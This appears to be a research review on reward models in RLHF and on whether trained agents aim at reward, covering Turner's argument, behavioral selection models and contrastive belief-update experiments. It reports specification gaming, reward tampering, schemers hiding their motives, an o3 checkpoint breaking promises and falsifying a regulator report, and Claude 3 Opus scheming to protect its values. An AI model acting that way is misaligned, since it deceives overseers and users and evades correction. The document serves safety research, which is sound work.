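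Reward variance measures how widely a reward model's scores for the policy's own replies are spread around their average. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the time needed to raise true quality by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to 1 divided by the cube root of this variance. Training with a perfectly accurate reward model can therefore take arbitrarily longer than training with one that ranks almost every pair of replies wrongly, as long as the inaccurate model gives a high enough score to one good reply. This comparison assumes a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every reply.

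They also tested the idea on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using another reward model to represent the truth. Four of their training signals were:

| Training signal | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own replies | Accuracy on replies from an existing dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on the policy's own replies | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Reward model trained on the existing dataset | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
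| True reward | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward with the scores squeezed together | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed version raised true quality much more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on an imperfect reward model worked better than training on the true reward. Over longer runs, true quality under the imperfect models levelled off sooner and could fall. After one pass, the improvement in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own replies. The negative correlation comes from a few signals, one of which the researchers had squeezed on purpose, so it doesn't mean that accuracy usually does harm. An average of variance and accuracy predicted improvement best, with a correlation of 0.94.

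The same reward model can give widely different scores to one policy's replies and similar scores to another's, so the best reward model for training depends on the policy. Razin and colleagues confirmed this with several language models and publicly available reward models. The spread of scores doesn't matter when a developer samples several replies and sends the one with the highest score, because that method uses only the ranking.

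### Errors that help

An inaccurate reward can also train better behaviour than an accurate one. Suppose a robot's owner cares only about whether it finishes a ten-step task, and at first it gets each step right half the time. If it is rewarded only for finishing, it will succeed about once in 1,000 attempts and learn almost nothing from the rest. A reward for each correct step doesn't match what the owner wants, but the robot can start learning from it at once. Engineers call this reward shaping. The formula in the commuter example shapes rewards without changing which policies are best, but cruder rewards for progress can leave an agent stuck short of the goal.

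*Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (2014) describes a more general version, the optimal reward problem. An agent with limited reasoning abilities may do badly at a task when it tries to maximise the reward that defines the task, and do better with a different reward. The designer then has to search for the reward function that produces the best results from that particular agent.

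*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that even scoring a decent reply too low can help training. In its example, the best reply has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8 and all the others have −1. Suppose the policy starts by giving the mediocre reply 20% of the time and the best one 1% of the time. Training pushes each reply up or down by its probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. The average is −0.62, so the push on the mediocre reply is 0.2 × 1.42 = 0.28, while the push on the best reply is only 0.016. The policy soon gives the mediocre reply nearly every time, and then improves very slowly because it rarely gives the best one. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre reply −1, its push becomes slightly negative and the best reply's rises to 0.020. Shang and colleagues prove that this error can save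 an arbitrarily large amount of training time if the best reply is rare enough at the start, assuming a simple policy in which learning about one reply doesn't affect the others.

In one set of experiments, a small language model was trained to follow two instructions at once, such as starting with a verb and meeting some other condition. When the model already followed one instruction much more often than the other, giving half a point for each could teach it only the easier one, while rewarding only complete success could teach it both. But in other such cases, partial credit taught both instructions quickly and the stricter reward failed, so developers can't tell which reward will work from how often the model follows each instruction before training alone.

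Random errors in the reward that average to zero don't change the average update, and *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) shows that the extra variability they cause shrinks as the number of samples grows. But the wrong score for the invented investor is the same every time the policy writes that reply, so more samples don't average it out.

### Limiting drift and collecting fresh comparisons

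The drift penalty is one defence against overoptimisation, and a value of 0.5 or more prevents the collapse in the first table. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked much like stopping training early, because it gave no better quality for the same amount of drift, though they warn that this may depend on their settings. Stopping early is still useful if developers know when to stop. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tests a cautious stopping rule that prevented any fall in true reward in every simulated environment. But the rule lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

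How well the penalty works depends on how common very large errors are. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if errors become rare quickly enough as they get larger, the best policy under a weak penalty can reach very high true quality. Otherwise, some policies earn an arbitrarily high score while staying very close to the starting model and being no better than it. The reward models they examined seemed to fall into the first case, but they point out that future sources of reward may not.

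Another defence is to collect new comparisons as the policy changes, so that people rate the replies it has moved towards. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, simulated four rounds of this with small models. In the first round, true quality collapsed when the policy drifted far enough, but by the fourth it no longer collapsed. Most of the gains came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained at the end. Pooling the comparisons from every round and restarting from the original policy each time worked best, since a policy that had learned to exploit the reward model often failed to recover. In the investor example, one round of new comparisons would probably be enough, because the policy would be giving the bad reply constantly and raters could hardly miss it.

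### Does benchmark accuracy predict the trained model?

If accuracy were a poor guide, developers would have to train a policy on each reward model before choosing one. Some evidence suggests that accuracy is a useful guide. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports a correlation of 0.77 between its measures and the quality of the trained models, and accuracy was among the best of those measures. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) used 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 replies, and found a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark accuracy and the quality of the chosen replies.

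Accuracy predicted results much less well when Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning. Very weak reward models gave poor results, but those with benchmark scores from about 50 to 68 all did about equally well. Some of the highest-scoring ones barely improved the policy because their base model differed from the policy's. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary for good training but not sufficient. This fits the results above, since choosing among 16 drafts keeps replies close to the starting policy, while reinforcement learning can move them far from it.

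Shang and colleagues trained each of four language models with 13 reward models. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the language model's improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Accuracy usually predicted improvement better when they ignored errors that their theory classes as harmless, but still only weakly. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that a reward model with a higher benchmark score did not always produce a better chatbot. In its experiments, a policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised its score by writing longer replies, which happened much less with a 72-billion-parameter reward model.

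*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) offers one explanation of how two equally accurate reward models can give such different results. It compares two reward models that write out their reasons before choosing a reply and that scored within a point of each other on three benchmarks. When the researchers used each to train the same language model, its quality improved steadily with the first and collapsed with the second, even though rewards kept rising in both cases. The second reward model had given unsound reasons for 37% to 62% of its correct choices, depending on the benchmark, compared with 20% to 40% for the first. A reward model might, for example, prefer a comforting reply to someone whose presentation went badly because the reply has bullet points. The benchmark counts that choice as correct, but a language model trained with that reward model can get more reward by adding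 bullet points than by comforting the person.

Lai and colleagues then trained reward models to get both the choice and the reason right. On one benchmark, the larger of their two models gave unsound reasons for 29% of its correct choices, compared with 47% when trained on choices alone. Its accuracy rose by less than a point. Language models trained with the new reward models did better at science, coding and general tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Pro set the standard for a sound reason, since it wrote the reference answers and did the grading, so the reward models may partly have learned to reason like Gemini.

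## Do trained agents aim at reward?

A language model trained with a reward model that scores bullet points highly may add them to get reward or only out of habit. As with the flattering chatbot, only a model aiming at reward would change its style if it learned that the scoring had changed.

### Turner's argument

Turner wrote *Reward is not the optimization target* against a view he thought was common, that a very intelligent agent trained by reinforcement learning would try to get as much reward as possible. His argument has roughly these steps:

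1. Reward changes an agent's network so that whatever led to the rewarded action has more influence in similar situations.
2. So the most direct way for an agent to start aiming at reward is for thoughts about reward to already be guiding its actions when it earns some.
3. Early in training, other things guide its actions.
4. Training therefore gives it other goals first.
5. An agent that has other goals, and understands that reward would change them, has a reason to avoid seeking reward.

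He concludes that reward probably won't be a trained agent's main goal, though it may be a minor one.

The first step describes the policy gradient update in everyday terms. Turner's example is someone who goes for pizza with friends. The taste triggers reward in her brain, which strengthens the thoughts that got her there, such as "the pizza shop is nearby". If she had been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, the same process would have made her a little more likely to act for the sake of reward. Turner originally said reward strengthens computations the agent already has, but he corrected this in November 2022 because an update can also create new ones. The correction weakens the second step slightly, since an agent could in principle acquire thoughts about reward even if it had none before.

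For the later steps, Turner imagines a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot eventually works out that the button strengthens whatever it has just done. It could seize the button and press it all day, but its training has strengthened picking up rubbish, not pressing buttons. It can also foresee that pressing the button would make it care about the button instead, so less rubbish would end up in the bin. Turner thinks people avoid addictive drugs for similar reasons. This fifth step assumes an agent that plans ahead and protects its goals, so it doesn't apply to a network that has only habits.

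Turner also makes two conceptual claims that don't depend on what happens early in training. One is that training an agent with reward does not by definition make reward its goal. The other is that a reward function is not a statement of how good outcomes are. The commuter's two reward functions illustrate the second claim. One gives 3 for going to the café and the other gives −8, yet both make the café route the best policy.

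### Objections from selection and planning

Turner argues that training need not produce agents that aim at reward, even though it favours policies that earn a lot of it. He points out that evolution favoured organisms that passed on their genes, but people mostly don't aim at passing on their genes. He also notes that if an agent earns reward exactly when it reaches a certain object, and that object is the only red thing around, training favours reaching red things just as strongly as getting reward. This is a good argument, but it leaves open which of the equally favoured goals an agent will end up with.

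Some agents search for high reward. AlphaZero considers many possible moves and favours those with the best estimated chance of winning. A developer who generates twenty drafts and sends the highest-scoring one is also searching for high reward. Turner accepts that reward can be an agent's goal, as it is for AIXI, a theoretical agent defined as maximising reward. But he doesn't expect a system that searches as AlphaZero does to become a reward optimizer. In 2023 he added a note limiting his essay to policy gradient methods that don't plan with an explicit model of the environment.

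Even these simple methods can train an agent that responds to reward while it acts. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two levers, and only the left one gives reward. A basic network learns to pull the left lever. If the researchers then stop training and move the reward to the right lever, the network keeps pulling the left one indefinitely. Now suppose they train a network that has a memory and receives its past rewards as input, and they switch which lever gives reward from time to time during training. After training, when the left lever stops giving reward, this network pulls it a few more times and then changes to the right one, although its weights no longer change. The training rule was the same in both cases, so we can't infer from the rule alone that an agent will ignore reward.

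The second network still might not count as a reward optimizer in Turner's sense, because in the lever game it never has to choose between the reward and the task.

### What Turner kept and what he withdrew

Language models create a more serious problem for the third step. They are trained on text about reinforcement learning, graders and reward before their own reinforcement learning begins, so thoughts about reward can guide their actions from the start. In 2022 Turner dismissed the possibility that an agent would think about reward early in training, asking why it wouldn't equally think about the blue walls of its room. He has since withdrawn this argument, saying he hadn't understood how much language models would already have learned. A model about to write code has more reason to think about tests than about blue walls, because its training text often mentions that code must pass tests.

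Turner stands by his two conceptual claims and denies that the cheating now common in language models refutes his essay, because "reward hacking" can mean two things. It can mean specification gaming, in which a model earns a high score in a way the designers did not intend, for example by special-casing tests. It can also mean seeking the reward signal itself, which might lead a model to overwrite the program that calculates it. Turner thinks researchers have seen a great deal of specification gaming and almost no spontaneous pursuit of the signal. He cites an experiment in which Anthropic gradually encouraged a Claude model to tamper with its own reward function. The model did so in far fewer than 1% of trials.

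The distinction is useful, but it doesn't explain why a model games a specification. The model might special-case tests out of habit, or because it expects this to fool the grader. Turner acknowledges that a model's written reasoning doesn't settle this either. A model that writes "To get higher reward, I should do this" might be talking loosely about doing well, imitating how AIs talk in stories, seeking reward as a step towards some other goal, or seeking reward for its own sake.

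He now thinks reward optimization is more likely than he did in 2022, partly because models are trained on many predictions that clever AIs will pursue reward, and may act accordingly. He still predicts that standard reinforcement learning won't produce it. He would consider that prediction wrong if a trained system tried to influence the reward signal itself and, across varied tasks, chose getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward more than 70% of the time. This would count only if nobody had instructed the system to maximise reward or trained it on examples of doing so.

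### Different motives that earn the same reward

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, address the question that Turner's red object leaves open. They treat an AI's decisions as the result of many "cognitive patterns", which gain or lose influence according to the behaviour they cause. A pattern might be a tendency to grab nearby rubbish, or a motivation, which favours whatever actions the AI expects to lead to a particular result. To predict which patterns will survive training, we ask how much influence each would gain through the actions it favours.

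Their example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests it passes plus a score from a reward model. If one of the tests is wrong, a model that only wants to write correct code fails it and loses a little reward. A model that wants reward passes it, and so does a model that wants to stay in use so it can carry out later plans. A model that only wants to pass tests, right or wrong, earns slightly less than the highest reward, but one that also wants a high score from the reward model earns the highest.

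Training strengthens some motives only if the AI can't act on them directly. An AI that wants a high number in the log file where its rewards are recorded might edit the file. That wouldn't strengthen the motive, because the training algorithm doesn't read the log. If the AI can't edit the file, its best option is to earn reward by passing the tests, and training then strengthens the motive.

Mallen and Shlegeris describe several kinds of motive that could earn a model the highest possible reward in this simple setting. These motives can lead to different behaviour in what is sometimes called an honest test, where developers credibly offer a model high reward for doing something harmful. If the model accepts, the developers have a reason to retrain it before release.

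| What the model wants | What it does in the honest test | What it does after release |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Accepts | Probably whatever it thinks a grader would reward |
| To keep its influence | Declines | Tries to stay in use |
| Some long-term result, such as more paperclips | Declines | Tries to gain power that will help later |
| A patchwork of narrower things, such as passing tests and pleasing users | Depends on which of them the offer engages | Depends on the patchwork, but often much the same as in training |

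A schemer is a model that has a long-term goal and behaves well in training only because this gets it released. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is one of a family of simple motives that training favours equally.

How much reward a motive earns doesn't fully determine whether a trained model will have it, because training rarely finds the best policy. Many models finish training without trying some of the cheats that would have earned reward. Mallen and Shlegeris therefore compare their model to Bayesian inference, where a hypothesis can fit the evidence perfectly and still be unlikely because it was unlikely to begin with. Reward-seeking may have an advantage because one simple motive works in every task, while a patchwork of motives may have an advantage because acting on a habit is quicker than reasoning about graders. Many different long-term goals would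 make a model scheme, but models can also imitate a large body of human writing that favours ordinary helpfulness. We don't know how to weigh these considerations.

Developers can change what training favours by correcting the faulty tests, or by telling the model during training that special-casing is allowed, so that following instructions no longer reduces its reward. They can also look for bad motives before release, but this could favour schemers, which have a reason to hide their motives.

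The approach works less well if early accidents have lasting effects. An AI that is caught and penalised the first few times it tries a cheat may never try a subtler version that would have worked. Mallen and Shlegeris find this plausible, and say that their model would then be little help in predicting motives. Their model also leaves out the possibility that a sufficiently capable AI will think about its own motives and revise them.

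### Does varied training favour reward-seeking?

Task-specific habits are less useful when a model keeps meeting new kinds of task. Turner noted in 2022 that if an agent learns both to solve mazes and to write sonnets, every task might strengthen its thoughts about reward, while each task strengthens only the skills specific to it. The March 2026 post *Physics of RL* models this idea mathematically.

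The model divides attempts at a task into those where the AI reasons about reward and those where it doesn't. Each approach has its own chance of success, which rises with practice. Suppose an AI reasons about the grader in a share p of its attempts, and succeeds 80% of the time when it does and 40% of the time when it doesn't. By the same calculation as for frank and flattering replies, the average push towards reasoning about the grader is

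p × (1 − p) × (0.8 − 0.4)

Training stops favoring reward-seeking if the direct approach becomes equally successful. Reward-seeking therefore has to spread before that happens, which is hard if it starts out rare.

Training in more environments (kinds of task) can make up for the AI rarely reasoning about the grader at the start. Suppose that the AI gets one update per environment in each round, and that each update affects how often the AI reasons about the grader in every other environment a tenth as much as in its own. With 100 environments, the combined effect in each is 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9 times as large as with one environment. If the success rates stay the same, the number of rounds until the AI reasons about the grader half the time is as follows:

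| Share of attempts at the start | Environments | Rounds until the share reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | about 140 |
| 0.1% | 1 | about 1,270 |
| 0.1% | 100 | about 120 |

If the direct approach catches up after 500 rounds, the AI in the middle row will still be reasoning about the grader in less than 0.2% of its attempts and will have no reason to do it more often. The other two will be doing it in more than 99% of theirs. These numbers are invented and leave out gradual improvement, but the post's simulations show a similar trade-off. In them, reward-seeking takes over if training is varied enough, however rare it is at the start. Plotting the variety required against the initial rarity of reward-seeking gives roughly a straight line when both are on logarithmic scales.

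This result depends on strong assumptions. Reasoning about reward has to help on average, and skill at it has to carry over between tasks at least as well as direct skills do. It might, since an AI that can work out what one grader checks can probably do so for another. But a commenter on the post points out that arithmetic also carries over well, and it isn't reward-seeking. The result also assumes that getting better at a task directly does nothing for an AI that reasons about the grader, which the post's author considers unrealistic. The author recommends testing these assumptions on small language models before trusting the conclusion.

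In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues develop a more general framework, trait selection decomposition, which quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. They tested it on several training pipelines and models. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. With more environments, skills specific to one environment get fewer updates each, while a general strategy can improve with every update.

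### Teaching a model what its grader wants

To find out whether a real model seeks reward, we need to know whether it would act differently if it believed different things about the grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

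The researchers trained models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, style guides and meeting transcripts, written as if certain claims were true. The documents described what the grader rewarded but never showed an AI acting on it, so that a model couldn't copy the behaviour. The researchers didn't put the grader's preferences in the prompt because capable models may recognise this as a test. In one of their examples, a model chose what users wanted over what a grader wanted because it predicted that graders would reward that choice.

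In early attempts, a model's choice of style did not reliably show whom it was trying to please. The researchers trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about an invented European law requiring a certain style of code. The model concluded that the leadership would want to obey the law, so it adopted the style. Similarly, a model that aims only to please users might adopt the style a grader prefers because it infers that users like it too.

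The researchers solve this by setting the grader's preferences against the users'. One copy of a model learns that the grader likes single quotation marks in code and users like double ones. Another copy learns the reverse. If both copies follow the grader, they can't be doing so because they think users agree. The researchers measure how often each copy uses a given style and compare the two rates in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the chance that something happens and the chance that it doesn't. Changes in a rate close to 0% or 100% still show up on this scale.

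This tests for a cause because the two copies start with identical weights, receive similar amounts of similar text and attempt the same tasks. The only planned difference is what the text says about who wants what. If we only observed that models that talk about graders also cheat more, something else, such as long training on hard coding problems, could have caused both.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained one version of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to please users, another to please the grader and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trying to please. On three other sets of tasks, it worked for the grader and leadership versions, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers suspect that its training was too weak, partly because the original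 model already favoured the grader. This is plausible, but it is also the explanation most favourable to the method.

They also tested models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat for reward. Beliefs about the grader changed the coding style chosen by gpt-oss-120b by an average of 33 percentage points in the ordinary version and 86 in the cheating version. For Kimi K2.5, the change was 2 points in the ordinary version and 15 in the cheating version. So training a model to cheat on tests also made it more sensitive to a grader's harmless preferences about style.

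### Broken promises

The main experiment used four checkpoints saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers trained 36 versions of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three coding style features, six pairs of authorities (drawn from the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and the invented law), and two ways of assigning the preferences.

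On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided with the grader more than earlier ones. Learning more from documents is unlikely to fully explain this increase, because the later checkpoints' choices between the other authorities changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on short programming tasks, but smaller on some realistic coding exercises, where the evidence was mixed.

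Højmark and colleagues then tested whether models would break a promise, a more important behavior than their use of quotation marks. They taught some copies of an early and a late checkpoint that the grader rewarded finishing a task no matter what, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. They taught other copies the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and could complete its coding task only by breaking the promise.

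| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader rewarded finishing the task roughly doubled the early checkpoint's odds of breaking its promise and multiplied the late checkpoint's odds by nearly 70. In one example, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treated any broken promise as a failure. It then considered admitting that it couldn't do the task, wrote "Would grader mark that as a pass?", decided that the tests would fail, and made a promise it planned to break. The same pattern appeared in another test, where the model could succeed only by falsifying a report to a regulator.

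The late checkpoint broke its promise nearly 87% of the time before it read the documents, so believing that the grader wanted the task finished changed little. Believing that the grader wanted honesty made it behave honestly. If developers had tested the model where it expected a grader to check for honesty, they might have concluded that it was honest. The early checkpoint broke fewer promises after reading either version of the documents, probably because reading so much about honesty made honesty more prominent.

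### How far the result extends

A model that aims at reward for its own sake and a schemer that aims to avoid retraining would both follow the grader in this experiment. Højmark and colleagues' definition deliberately covers both. The difference matters most when no grader is present. A schemer would then have no reason to keep behaving well, and it is unclear what a model that aims only at reward would do.

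The checkpoints also had no safety training, so the result doesn't show how the o3 that OpenAI released would have behaved. Safety training might make a model care about honesty whatever the grader rewards, or it might teach the model that graders reward honesty, which would improve its behaviour without changing its motives. The researchers accept that some unnoticed difference between the documents could have favoured the grader.

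In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not reproduce the effect. This was a short course project, and Olmo 3 and o3 were trained differently, so it doesn't show that the o3 result was wrong. But it is a good reason not to assume that all reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers produces reward-seekers.

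The o3 result is some evidence against Turner's expectation that reward would be at most a minor goal. When the late checkpoint believed that the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished, it kept its promise, and so gave up the task, 91% of the time. This resembles Turner's case of choosing reward without the task. But a model might also keep a promise for its own sake, and the documents had made honesty more prominent. The model also made no attempt to influence the reward signal itself, as Turner's prediction requires. It did what it thought the grader would reward.

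The result does not undermine Turner's conceptual claims, and in some ways it supports them. The early and late checkpoints came from the same training run, but only the late one's behavior in the promise test depended heavily on its beliefs about the grader. If reward were an agent's goal by definition, we would expect both to follow the grader. The evidence is less favorable to his third step, because these models knew about graders before the run began and often mentioned them in their reasoning. On tests for reward-seeking, the early and late checkpoints reasoned explicitly about graders in about 30% of attempts.

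### What a model's choices reveal about its motives

A model's choices depend on its beliefs as well as its preferences, so its choices alone don't show what it prefers. Romeo's choice of poison, for example, didn't reveal his preferences to anyone who didn't know he thought Juliet was dead. But researchers can make two copies of a model, change a belief in one, and compare what the copies do. This gives them evidence about the model's motives that no record of its past choices can provide.

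An agent may still only act as if it had the motive we infer from its choices. Mallen and Shlegeris note that motives, like reward functions, can be made to fit any behaviour at all. They accept this because they use motives to predict behaviour and don't claim that anything inside the network looks like a motive. This approach gives us reason to call the late o3 checkpoint a reward-seeker if that description predicts its behaviour in new situations better than a list of its habits would. The two honesty tests are some evidence that the description does predict better.

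Some dispositions are hard to predict from what training rewarded. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents on more than 100 different sequences of one or more tasks, then observed them in over 250 unfamiliar environments. They found that salient features drove how the agents' behaviour carried over to new environments. For example, if an agent learns to go to a bright red door, its reward function may not distinguish between redness and doors, but the agent may pursue whichever is easier to notice. The CoinRun agent had similarly pursued one of two goals that training rewarded equally.

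Language models have less obvious dispositions too. According to Mallen and Shlegeris, Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model, rarely schemes, but it sometimes does so to protect its concern for animal welfare in conversations about animals, and its concern for avoiding harm in certain other conversations. It might have two separate goals that depend on the context, or it might care about both things all the time and show each concern only when it is relevant. Its choices in these conversations fit either explanation.

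An honest test could help distinguish a model that wants reward for its own sake from a schemer, which uses reward to keep its influence. The test offers the model high reward for something that will get it retrained. If the model accepts, that is good evidence that it puts reward first. If it declines, it may be a schemer, or it may not want to do harm. The test works only if the model believes the offer.

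Researchers can also look inside a model. Højmark and colleagues describe findings by Anthropic that Claude Fable 5 internally distinguishes training tasks that are easy to cheat on from those that are not, and that it sometimes reasons about graders without writing this down. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training. So the representation was helping the model score well, even when the model wrote nothing about a grader.
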